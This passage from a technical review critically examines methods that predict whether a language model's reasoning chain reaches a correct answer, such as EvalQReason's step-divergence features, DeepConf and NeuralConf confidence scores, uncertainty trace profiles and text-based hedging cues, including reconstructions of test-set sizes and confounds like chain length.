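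EvalQReason interprets a high CSD as a sign of drift or contradiction, but a step that correctly abandons a bad approach also produces one. Averaging the probabilities within a step also makes the result depend partly on which words the step uses. If a model is certain of "add" at one position and of "equals" at the next, the average gives each word a probability of one half and has an entropy of 0.69, even though the model was never uncertain. A high divergence may therefore only mean that the next step uses different words. The size of the published values suggests that this matters. On the easiest AIME problems, the KL divergence between neighbouring steps was about 4–6 in Qwen's correct chains and 6–10 in its incorrect ones. At a value of 5, the words of one step are typically about 150 times less likely in the next.

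A repetition penalty probably altered the probabilities that the study measured. Freja and colleagues generated text with a penalty of 1.2, which lowers the score (logit) of any token already in the text, and saved the scores through a setting called output_scores. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for the software they appear to have used, this setting returns processed scores, and a separate setting returns unprocessed ones. A thread on the company's forum, *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*, lists the repetition penalty as part of that processing. The standard penalty divides a positive score by 1.2, so a score of 24 becomes 20 and the token's odds fall about 55-fold. Working through a calculation requires repeating numbers, so the penalty could have affected both the measurements and the model's accuracy in mathematics.

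### Data, models and tuning

The chains come from three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. MathStral is a version of Mistral 7B tuned for mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a general model, and Qwen-Medicine is a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on 340,000 medical dialogues. MathStral and Qwen2.5 answered mathematics questions from Math-500 and 240 AIME problems, 80 at each of three difficulty levels. Qwen2.5 and Qwen-Medicine answered 1,243 multiple-choice medical licensing exam questions from MedQA.

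Each model wrote one chain per question, always choosing the most likely token, and was prompted to mark its steps with explicit markers such as "Step 1:". If a chain had no final answer after 512 tokens, the software tried again with a limit of 1,024 and then, if needed, 2,048. Each chain was labeled by whether its final answer was correct.

The classical detectors are logistic regression, a support vector machine and boosted trees. According to the paper, they use 21 summary features: four for each of the three divergence measures, three for cosine similarity and six for the entropy difference. The neural detectors are a feed-forward network, a GRU and an LSTM, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. They receive five numbers for each pair of steps, in order. After tuning, Freja and colleagues selected learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005, L2 penalties from 0.00001 to 0.1 and dropout rates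 from 0.01 to 0.3. They pad chains to the same length within each batch, but they don't explain how the feed-forward network, which needs a fixed number of inputs, handles batches padded to different lengths.

### The published results

The table gives the best F1 that each group of detectors reached with CSD features. The target class is "correct", so the scores measure how well a detector accepts right answers. The floor is the F1 of a detector that accepts every chain, calculated here from the published counts.

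| Data | Language model | Correct / wrong chains | Floor | Best classical F1 | Best neural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | MathStral | 62 / 178 | 0.41 | 0.57 (logistic regression) | 0.77 (all three tied) |
| AIME | Qwen2.5 | 33 / 201 | 0.25 | 0.57 (support vector machine) | 0.86 (feed-forward) |
| Math-500 | MathStral | 207 / 270 | 0.61 | 0.77 (support vector machine) | 0.88 (feed-forward) |
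| Math-500 | Qwen2.5 | 239 / 256 | 0.65 | 0.75 (two tied) | 0.81 (LSTM) |
| MedQA | Qwen2.5 | 592 / 651 | 0.65 | 0.59 (logistic regression) | 0.70 (LSTM) |
| MedQA | Qwen-Medicine | 536 / 721 | 0.60 | 0.59 (logistic regression) | 0.63 (all three tied) |

The neural detectors gain 13.5 F1 points on average. Their best ROC-AUC in the abstract is 0.97, from the feed-forward network on AIME with Qwen2.5. For the classical detectors, the abstract reports an F1 of 0.78 and a ROC-AUC of 0.82 with CSD, but the 0.78 comes from boosted trees on SFC features. The best classical F1 with CSD is 0.77.

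CSD outperforms SFC in some settings but not others, although Freja and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. With classical detectors on AIME with Qwen2.5, CSD leads by 17 F1 points. On Math-500 with Qwen2.5, SFC matches or beats CSD for all three classical detectors. The best F1 on AIME with MathStral, 0.86, comes from an LSTM using SFC features.

EvalQReason attributes the neural gains to the order of the steps, but the results for the individual networks don't support that explanation well. The two best CSD results, 0.88 and 0.86, come from the feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier steps. Across the 12 combinations of data, language model and feature type, the feed-forward network has the highest F1 in five, the LSTM in three and the GRU in one, and all three networks tie in the other three. The feed-forward network can still pick up a step's position and the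 chain's length from its input slots. The study doesn't include an experiment that shuffles the steps before training, which would show how much their order contributes.

### How many chains the scores rest on

Freja and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but only certain whole-number counts can produce a given combination of accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. All the counts below are inferred from these scores, which are rounded to two decimals.

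The feed-forward network on AIME with Qwen2.5 has an F1 of 0.86, an accuracy of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 0.98. The F1 is consistent with the network accepting three correct chains and making one mistake, since 6/7 is 0.857. One mistake gives an accuracy of 0.96 only if the test set has between 23 and 28 chains. The mistake was accepting a wrong chain, because rejecting a correct one would have lowered the balanced accuracy far more. A tenth of the 234 chains, rounded up, is 24, and a proportional split would put three correct chains in a test set of that size. These counts reproduce all three scores. Doubling every count, for a test set of 48, would also reproduce them, but a proportional split would then include seven correct chains, not six.

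| Data, language model and features | Detector | F1 | Test chains (correct) | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen2.5, CSD | Feed-forward | 0.86 | 24 (3) | 3 | 1 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5, CSD | GRU | 0.80 | 24 (3) | 2 | 0 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5, CSD | LSTM | 0.75 | 24 (3) | 3 | 2 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5, CSD | Boosted trees | 0.50 | 24 (3) | 1 | 0 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5, CSD | Support vector machine | 0.57 | 36 (5) | 2 | 0 |
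| AIME, MathStral, SFC | LSTM | 0.86 | 24 (6) | 6 | 2 |
| AIME, MathStral, CSD | LSTM | 0.77 | 24 (6) | 5 | 2 |
| Math-500, MathStral, CSD | Feed-forward | 0.88 | 48 (21) | 21 | 6 |
| Math-500, MathStral, CSD | GRU | 0.77 | 48 (21) | 20 | 11 |
| Math-500, MathStral, CSD | Support vector machine | 0.77 | 48 (21) | 17 | 6 |

The largest gain in the study, 29 points on AIME with Qwen2.5, therefore depends on three correct chains. A detector that accepts half of all correct chains would accept all three one time in eight. The comparison also appears to use different test sets. The support vector machine's scores can't come from 24 chains with three correct, but they fit 36 chains (15% of the data) with five correct. The boosted trees' scores do fit the 24-chain set, which means they accepted one of the three correct chains.

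On AIME with Qwen2.5, the GRU has a higher ROC-AUC than the feed-forward network but a lower F1, which shows how much the threshold matters. The GRU's ROC-AUC of 1.00 means it ranked every correct chain above every wrong one, but one correct chain fell below its threshold, which lowered its F1.

On AIME with MathStral, the gap between 0.86 for SFC and 0.77 for CSD could come from a single chain. In that case, the LSTM would have accepted all six correct chains with SFC and five of the six with CSD, plus two wrong chains with each. The 0.86 would also fit a test set of 36, which would mean that the two scores come from different chains. Either way, the gap doesn't show which features are better in general.

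The Math-500 result is based on more data. If the test set had 48 chains, the feed-forward network classified all 21 correct chains as correct, the support vector machine classified 17 of them as correct, and each also accepted six wrong chains. The 11-point gain would then come from four chains. For a test set of that size, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of 0.80 to 1.00 for the network's ROC-AUC of 0.90, and 0.68 to 0.94 for the support vector machine's 0.81. The rounded scores would also fit larger test sets, such as 96 chains for the network, which would make the intervals narrower.

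The selection of results adds to the uncertainty. Freja and colleagues trained neural detectors in 36 combinations, and the headline figures are among the best results. Their appendix mentions choosing settings on validation sets, but the main text describes only a split into training and test data. A validation set with a tenth of the Qwen2.5 AIME chains would contain about three correct answers, too few to choose settings reliably. They report no uncertainty intervals or repeated splits.

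### The MedQA result

On MedQA, the best neural F1 scores are 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and 0.63 for Qwen-Medicine, only slightly above the floors of 0.65 and 0.60. The best classical scores are below both floors. F1 is a poor measure of performance when the floors are this high.

With Qwen-Medicine, changing from logistic regression to an LSTM raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.63, which the paper counts as a gain of four points. But accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.51, below the 0.57 that rejecting every chain would give. The LSTM's accuracy and balanced accuracy imply that it accepted over 90% of the correct chains and roughly 80% of the wrong ones. Its ROC-AUC of 0.62 is no better than the classical detectors' 0.60 to 0.63. With Qwen2.5, the LSTM and GRU seem to improve on the classical detectors, with ROC-AUCs of 0.68 and 0.67 against at most 0.60. The feed-forward network reached 0.62, so this is the study's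 best evidence for recurrent models. The improvement is still small, and if the test set had a tenth of the chains, the interval around 0.68 would run from about 0.59 to 0.77.

Freja and colleagues infer that medical reasoning relies on different mechanisms from mathematical reasoning. *CoRA* (2026) found a similar contrast with different measurements. It trained logistic regression on features of the wording of chains from three open models, with 500 test questions per data set. On mathematical word problems the ROC-AUC was between 0.67 and 0.82 before any further training of the models, but on MedQA it was between 0.54 and 0.59. Elementary science questions were about as hard to classify, at 0.50 to 0.61, so the difficulty isn't specific to medicine. These questions depend more on knowing facts, and a model can state a false fact in a fluent and orderly chain.

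The question format may also contribute. Suppose a model knows the answer to 30% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It would get 47.5% right, close to Qwen2.5's score on MedQA, and more than a third of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Measuring reasoning quality could not identify those answers as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are very rare. The MedQA chains are also short. Freja and colleagues class three to five steps as a medium length, which gives only two to four CSD values per measure.

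Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found a stronger signal in medical questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They asked nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and recorded the probability of the answer letter. This probability predicted whether the answer was right with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 to 0.87, and 0.73 for Llama 3.1-8b, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the result isn't directly comparable, but it shows that token probabilities carry information about medical answers. Averaging over a whole step could easily dilute that information.

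Individual reasoning steps also contain a signal. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.746 for a probe applied to 1,464 labelled steps that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for Indian medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection. Excluding every step with a hedging word such as "might" or "unclear" lowered the ROC-AUC only to 0.744.

Results also depend on which probability is measured. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cut each chain after every step, added a short prompt asking for the answer and read the probability of each option. They tested the same Qwen model on four general multiple-choice sets, none of them MedQA. An average of the probability of the model's final choice, weighted toward later steps, had a ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the entropy of the output. The weak MedQA scores in EvalQReason are therefore evidence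 about step-averaged divergences, and medical reasoning may still have other detectable patterns.

### The comparison with other methods

The paper's comparison table gives EvalQReason an F1 of 88.0 on mathematics, ahead of 79.6 for ReasonEval, a language model fine-tuned to score steps. The feed-forward network behind the 88.0 was trained on chains with correctness labels, which required reference answers, although the table lists EvalQReason as unsupervised, with no training. The method does not need human labels for individual steps.

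The competing scores come from other data sets and other tasks. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the source of the ReasonEval figure, tested methods on 159 solutions that all reached the right final answer, though 83 had an incorrect step. Under EvalQReason's labels, all of them would count as correct, so its detectors could not be trained or meaningfully scored on this set. The table's 70.1 for Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, and its scores of about 50 for two text-similarity methods come from the same paper.

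Two further scores, 62.6 and 78.7, come from ProcessBench, where a method must identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution correct. Zheng and colleagues also report 88.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini on the same problems. That is higher than EvalQReason's score, but the comparison omits it.

The F1 formulas differ too, though this has little effect here. ReasonEval's figure averages the F1 of the two classes, and the ProcessBench figure is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and sound solutions. On the reconstructed Math-500 counts, both formulas give 0.875, the same as EvalQReason's F1 for correct answers. More importantly, EvalQReason predicts whether the final answer is right, while the other methods check the reasoning for errors.

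### The signal in mathematics

Math-500 provides the best evidence that divergence between steps carries information. Its classes are nearly balanced, and all 24 combinations of language model, feature type and detector have a ROC-AUC between 0.74 and 0.90. On a test set of 48 chains, even the lowest would have a confidence interval starting at 0.59, above the chance level of 0.5. The 24 results share much of their data, so they aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain them all.

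Averages over the Math-500 results also describe the detectors better than the headline scores do. The classical detectors average 0.78, the GRU and LSTM together 0.82, and the feed-forward network 0.87. Neural detectors may therefore have a modest advantage on these measurements, but nothing in the results suggests that it comes from recurrence. CSD averages 0.82 and SFC 0.79, a difference too small to show which is better.

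Part of the signal probably comes from chain length. With Qwen2.5 on Math-500, 60% of chains with up to six steps were correct, 41% of those with seven to ten, and 31% of longer ones. The published percentages fit groups of 214, 236 and 45 chains, and ranking chains by group alone gives a ROC-AUC of 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.56 to 0.60 for the other three mathematics sets. Exact step counts might give higher values. On MedQA, accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length. Qwen2.5 was right in 51% of short chains, 46% of medium ones and 58% of long ones. Length could therefore explain some of the contrast between mathematics and medicine.

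Question difficulty is harder to rule out. Divergence rose with difficulty for both right and wrong answers, so a detector could do well by recognising hard problems. Correct chains still had lower average divergence within each AIME difficulty level, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. But these levels are broad groups based on a problem's position in the exam, and each model wrote only one chain per question. A direct test would compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

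## Detectors that read the model's confidence over time

EvalQReason measures how much a model's token probabilities change from one reasoning step to the next. Other studies measure how concentrated the probabilities are at each token and call this the model's confidence. Each chain of reasoning becomes a series of numbers, and a detector looks for patterns in the series without using the text.

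### Why confidence should track errors

At many points in a calculation, only one continuation is correct. A model that can work it out gives that continuation nearly all the probability, while a model that can't spreads the probability over several candidates, and sampling may then select a wrong one. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 and the software samples directly from these probabilities, the model writes a wrong digit in 40% of chains.

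In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that entropy spiked at the step where a chain first went wrong, and that invalid steps had higher entropy on average than valid ones. They studied competition mathematics chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the invalid steps.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model's uncertainty changes over a single chain of reasoning. The model had to work out how much more likely one dice event was than another, and it considered both the difference and the ratio of the two probabilities. It wrongly chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. At that choice, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But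 the chain had many other peaks, and the largest came at its opening and at the heading above the final answer, neither of which contained an error.

Confidence also dips in correct chains. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, measured confidence around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It dropped to 1.0–1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains. On GSM8K, incorrect chains had slightly more of these words, 7.7 per thousand tokens against 6.9. A single dip is therefore weak evidence of an error, and detectors have to summarise the whole confidence series or learn a pattern from it.

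### NeuralConf and the fixed scores behind it

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed the confidence score that several later studies use. It takes the k largest probabilities at a token and averages their negative logarithms:

c = −(1/k) Σ_j ln p_j

A high score means high confidence. When one candidate takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, whose very negative logarithms raise the score. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

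DeepConf, a method from Fu and colleagues, reduces the confidence series to one number by a fixed rule, with no training. One rule averages confidence over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A variant, Bottom-10Conf, averages the lowest tenth of the windows. A third rule, TailConf, averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues chose the tail because reasoning often gets worse late in long chains and the final steps matter most for the answer.

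Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained network could make better use of the same confidence values. Their detector, NeuralConf, receives only the last 2,048 values of a chain, computed with k = 20. A one-dimensional convolutional network compresses them into a short vector, which a small final layer uses to score the answer's correctness between 0 and 1. Training used final-answer labels and class weights. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated 128 chains per question. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and mathematics and science subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

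NeuralConf had a higher ROC-AUC than TailConf on all three benchmarks and at all ten input lengths, from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Liu and colleagues plot these results without numerical values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely. NeuralConf improved as its input grew, whereas TailConf often levelled off or got worse. They also tested 64-token windows at different positions to locate the signal. Windows near the end generally did better, and the last tokens of a chain were generally more informative than the same number of tokens from the start.

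The scores can also weight votes, so that each chain's vote counts in proportion to its score and the answer with the largest total wins. Suppose 70 of 128 chains give the same wrong answer and the other 58 give the right one. The right answer wins only if its chains score about 21% higher on average. The table gives the accuracy of each voting method, with the number of correct answers out of 300 test questions in brackets.

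| Voting method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.933 (280) | 0.947 (284) | 0.817 (245) |
| TailConf, best 90% of chains | 0.937 (281) | 0.947 (284) | 0.820 (246) |
| TailConf, best 10% of chains | 0.923 (277) | 0.937 (281) | 0.747 (224) |
| Bottom-10Conf, best 90% of chains | 0.937 (281) | 0.947 (284) | 0.813 (244) |
| Bottom-10Conf, best 10% of chains | 0.920 (276) | 0.927 (278) | 0.733 (220) |
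| NeuralConf, mean of five training runs | 0.941 (282.2) | 0.949 (284.8) | 0.824 (247.2) |

NeuralConf answered about two more questions correctly than majority voting on GSM8K and MMLU, and less than one more on MATH. It beat the better TailConf setting by about one question per benchmark. These gains are too small to be convincing. If NeuralConf and majority voting had disagreed on only two GSM8K questions, NeuralConf would win both by chance one time in four.

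Keeping only the most confident 10% of chains did worse than majority voting on every benchmark. This left about 13 chains to vote on each question, which Liu and colleagues think was too few. Fu and colleagues used 512 chains, so their 10% filter left about 51, with mixed results. On HMMT25, a set of 30 competition problems, filtering by TailConf raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9%, a gain of about four problems. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%.

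Weighted voting is also an insensitive test of a detector, because the weights can help only when the majority is wrong and at least one chain is right. With 16 chains per problem from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Mallappa found that majority voting solved 92.0% of a set of MATH500 problems, while at least one chain was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect detector could have added only half a percentage point. On GSM8K the figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, so a detector could have added up to seven points.

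### How much of the signal is chain length

Wrong chains tend to be longer, so a confidence score can predict errors just by tracking length. To test this, Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems, leaving out those that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer. Mallappa computed ROC-AUC only between chains for the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not inflate the result.

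DeepConf's lowest-window score had a within-problem AUC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Ranking chains from shortest to longest did better on MATH500, at 0.715, and about as well on GSM8K, at 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could predict, its AUC fell to 0.486 on MATH500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, which is chance level.

The lowest-window score tends to fall as chains get longer because confidence has more opportunities to drift down, just as the lowest of ten dice rolls is usually lower than the lowest of two. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would remove nearly all of this effect if the values were independent, but confidence drifts too slowly for the averaging to remove it. Mallappa checked this within single MATH500 chains. Extending the portion analyzed from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144 reduced the lowest window average by 0.74, but by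 only 0.15 when the same values were shuffled.

TailConf is an average rather than a minimum, so this explanation doesn't fully apply to it. But three quarters of the answered GSM8K chains were shorter than 2,048 tokens, and for those TailConf is just the average confidence of the whole chain. That average also fell to chance once the effect of length was removed.

NeuralConf may also rely on chain length. It received most GSM8K chains in full, so it could learn to recognise where a chain begins and infer its length. Giving it more tokens would then improve detection even if the extra confidence values were useful only for inferring length. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a detector that uses length alone.

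Some of the confidence signal seems to be independent of length. Confidence fluctuates more from one token to the next in wrong chains. A logistic regression on the strength of fluctuations at eight speeds had a within-problem AUC of 0.601 on GSM8K after correcting for length, with an interval of 0.543 to 0.657. On MATH500, where only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers, its AUC was 0.509.

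### Profiles of a whole chain

Grünefeld and colleagues summarise each chain in an *uncertainty trace profile* of 30 numbers. They measure three kinds of uncertainty at every token:

- the entropy of the distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is largest when p is 0.5
- how strongly p would respond to small changes in the model's weights

They then compute the same three series for the model's eventual answer instead of the next token. Each of the six series gives five features: its mean over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the chain, its slope, and how well a straight line fits it.

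The researchers trained logistic regression and boosted trees on one chain per question, with five-fold cross-validation. Logistic regression did better in nine of ten comparisons. The table gives logistic regression's ROC-AUC next to that of *self-certainty*, an untrained score that measures how far the model's distributions are from uniform, averaged over the chain. ProntoQA consists of small logic puzzles.

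| Language model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile works for all five models on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA it performs close to chance for two of them. For Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, it scores higher than the 0.702 reported for a method that builds attribution graphs from the model's internal computation. Most of the performance comes from uncertainty about the next token. Adding the answer series, which requires a second pass through the model at every token, raises ROC-AUC on GSM8K by at most 0.02.

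On GSM8K, the best of the five models reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues take this as a sign that errors can be detected early. But models not trained for long reasoning often solve a GSM8K problem in a few hundred tokens, so the first 300 may cover most of their reasoning.

The shape of the decline is less clear than the scores. Grünefeld and colleagues write in their abstract that uncertainty falls more steeply in correct chains, but in their discussion they associate a steeper slope with wrong ones. Their model-by-model results mostly support the abstract. The decline is more linear in correct chains for Llama-3.1, but in wrong chains for the two models trained for long reasoning.

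### Early windows and the commitment point

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a reasoning chain at which failure is easiest to predict. They computed five signals at each token: entropy, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the negative logarithm of the highest probability, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of candidate tokens nearly as probable as the top one. They used the mean and maximum of each signal over the first T tokens as ten features. They trained a logistic regression for each of six values of T, from 128 to 2,048, and for the full chain, and scored each by the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers.

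If an early window scores higher than the full chain, they call the best such window the *commitment point* and infer that the model settled on a wrong path early. They found this pattern in 14 of 23 combinations of model and data. For Gemma4-31B on coding problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.430 and the full chain 0.374. In the other nine combinations, which they label "persistent uncertainty", no early window clearly scored higher than the full chain.

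The statistical support for the commitment point is weaker than it appears. Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 "committed" cases have a positive difference between the best early window and the full chain, but they classified a case as committed only if that difference was positive. Their average gain of 0.013 is probably also too high, because it covers only those 14 cases, each at its best window.

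A commitment point also doesn't show that later tokens carry no information, because the features are averages and maxima, which later tokens can dilute. Suppose a failing chain has a mean entropy of 0.6 over its first 256 tokens and an ordinary 0.3 over the next 1,792. Its average over all 2,048 is about 0.34, so its difference from the ordinary level shrinks from 0.3 to 0.04. A sequence model could keep the early signal and still use the later tokens.

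### Temporal rules over steps

Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, describe patterns in confidence with signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity changes over time. A step's confidence is the average probability of its tokens. One rule might be that confidence is at or above 0.7 at every step, and another that it is at or below 0.7 in at least one step. The method calculates whether each rule holds and by how much. For steps with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.92, the first rule fails by 0.10 and the second holds by 0.10.

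A search program starts from 14 simple templates, combines them, and keeps the rules that best separate correct from incorrect reasoning chains. Typical rules for correct chains are that confidence never drops sharply or that it is high at the end. Typical rules for incorrect chains are that confidence drops sharply, ends low, or has both a low point and a high one. The rules for incorrect chains were more similar across tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the average overlap between rule sets from different tasks was 0.81 for incorrect chains and 0.47 for correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

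The full detector adds a small network that adjusts the thresholds for each question. On four benchmarks and three models, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. It beat a simple average-confidence baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.035 on average over all 12. The network also takes the question as input, so some of that gain may come from recognising hard questions. Calibration improved much more, but the baseline was not trained on correctness labels, and refitting its scores to such labels might have removed much of the difference. Detection could also be weak when calibration was good. For Llama-3-8B on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, the calibration error was only 0.009, but the ROC-AUC was 0.519, barely above chance.

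### What training adds

Trained detectors range from no better to much better than fixed scores on the same chains. The trace profile beat self-certainty by 0.29 for Llama-3.1 on GSM8K but did not beat it for Qwen-3. Mallappa's trained detector did not reliably beat DeepConf's lowest-window score before the correction for length.

Changing what the detector measures may matter more. STEP, by Yu and colleagues, tracks how probable the model's final multiple-choice answer was after each step, and it requires no training. Besides the Qwen results above, they tested Llama-3-8B on the same four sets, where STEP got a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the entropy of the output got 0.49 to 0.54. They did not train a detector on the same chains, so how much training would add to STEP is unknown. *TrAC* (2026) does train a detector. It asks the model for its answer again after the finished chain and checks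 whether the new answer matches the first. The detector then takes as input whether the answers match, the new answer's probabilities and a profile of the chain.

STEP's success seems to conflict with the trace profile, in which certainty about the eventual answer was less predictive than certainty about the next token. The type of question could explain this. A model can favour one option in a multiple-choice question before it has reasoned, but it usually can't predict the total in a word problem until it has done most of the calculations.

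### Early or late tokens

The studies disagree about which part of a chain is most informative. The trace profile worked with 300 tokens, and Thoria and colleagues often got their best scores from early windows. Zhu and colleagues found that over 85% of the transitions from a valid to an invalid step fell in the first 30% of the chain. Liu and colleagues, however, found more signal near the end. In STEP, results improved when later steps got more weight and worsened when earlier steps did, but the recommended weighting beat a plain average by less than 0.01 in ROC-AUC.

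Differences in study design explain much of this. Zhu and colleagues located where an error starts, which may not be where it is easiest to detect. Their wrong chains continued for many steps after the first error, and later invalid steps also had raised entropy, so an early mistake can leave evidence throughout the rest of the chain. Thoria and colleagues compared the beginning with the whole chain but never tested the end on its own. Only Liu and colleagues compared windows of equal length at different positions, so their evidence about position is the most direct.

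The end of a chain also includes the answer. Thoria and colleagues removed everything after the answer marker, while NeuralConf used the chain to its last token, so part of the late signal could be the model's confidence as it states its conclusion. Early tokens may mainly indicate that a question is hard. A clean comparison would use windows of equal length from both ends of the same chains, remove the answers, and compare attempts at the same question, but none of these studies did all three.

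### Errors made with steady confidence

Confidence can't reveal an error that the model makes with high confidence, such as a slip like "12 + 5 = 18", a misread question or a falsehood learned in training. After a misreading or a learned falsehood, every later step may follow correctly from the wrong starting point. Zhu and colleagues describe most failed chains as locally coherent after the first error.

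Two results illustrate how a model's confidence can fail to reveal a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the last steps eventually stopped helping, which they attribute to models becoming almost certain of their final choice whether it is right or wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong final answer was less sensitive to changes in the model's parameters than that of a right one. They interpret this as a sign that the training data supported the wrong answers well, though the measure is approximate.

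Confidence-based detectors have particular difficulty with questions that have a few plausible options. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, NeuralConf and TailConf were only modestly above chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though both did better with a 7-billion one. Wei and colleagues report that four confidence scores had an F1 of 0 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions with all three of their models, because the best threshold they found accepted every chain.

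Agreement between repeated samples has this weakness too, but it can still be the stronger signal. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues found that agreement among 15 chains predicted errors much better than confidence within one chain. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 0.78 for agreement and 0.42 for confidence. Adding the confidence features to agreement raised the area by 0.026 to 0.045 across the three models they tested, but the interval for each gain included zero.

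## Detectors that read only the text of the reasoning

Some detectors use only the text of a chain of reasoning. They count its words, classify its steps or compare it with other chains for the same question. Unlike confidence-based detectors, they don't need token probabilities, so anyone who can see the reasoning can use them.

### Words that express doubt

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) measured hedging as the share of sentences with a word such as "might" or "probably". On Omni-MATH, where DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both got about 70% of the problems right, the correlation between hedging and correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both scored about 9%, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.04. The strongest of these correlations explains only about 6% of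 the variation in correctness. The models also hedged about twice as often on the harder benchmark, so part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the questions.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right from wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of only 0.56. The study looked at answers, not reasoning chains.

A classifier can also learn which words predict whether an answer is right. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four language models label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons and briefly justify each label. They then trained five classifiers on weighted word counts from the justifications. The best, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), predicted whether the label was right with an F1 of 0.83. Its precision, recall and accuracy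 imply that the target class made up about 54% of the test set, so always predicting that class would give an F1 of about 0.70.

The random split makes this result hard to interpret, because different models' justifications of the same remark could appear in both the training and test data. The justifications also reveal which label the model chose, so the classifier could learn which labels are often wrong. Separate random forests for each label had F1 scores from 0.46 to 0.86.

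### Seven kinds of move

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, describe a reasoning chain by the kinds of moves it contains. They collected 44,662 chains from 12 models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. They derived the categories from the first three words of sentences rather than choosing them in advance. They kept openings that appeared in at least 100 chains and at least three benchmarks and contained only common words.

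This left 5,464 openings. A small language model turned each into a vector, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar vectors. Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven groups and chose seven because that grouping best matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's classification of sample passages.

| Move | Typical openings | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | starts a new operation |
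| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | refers to given facts |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | states what must hold |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | considers a possibility |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | raises a complication |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | signals a possible error |

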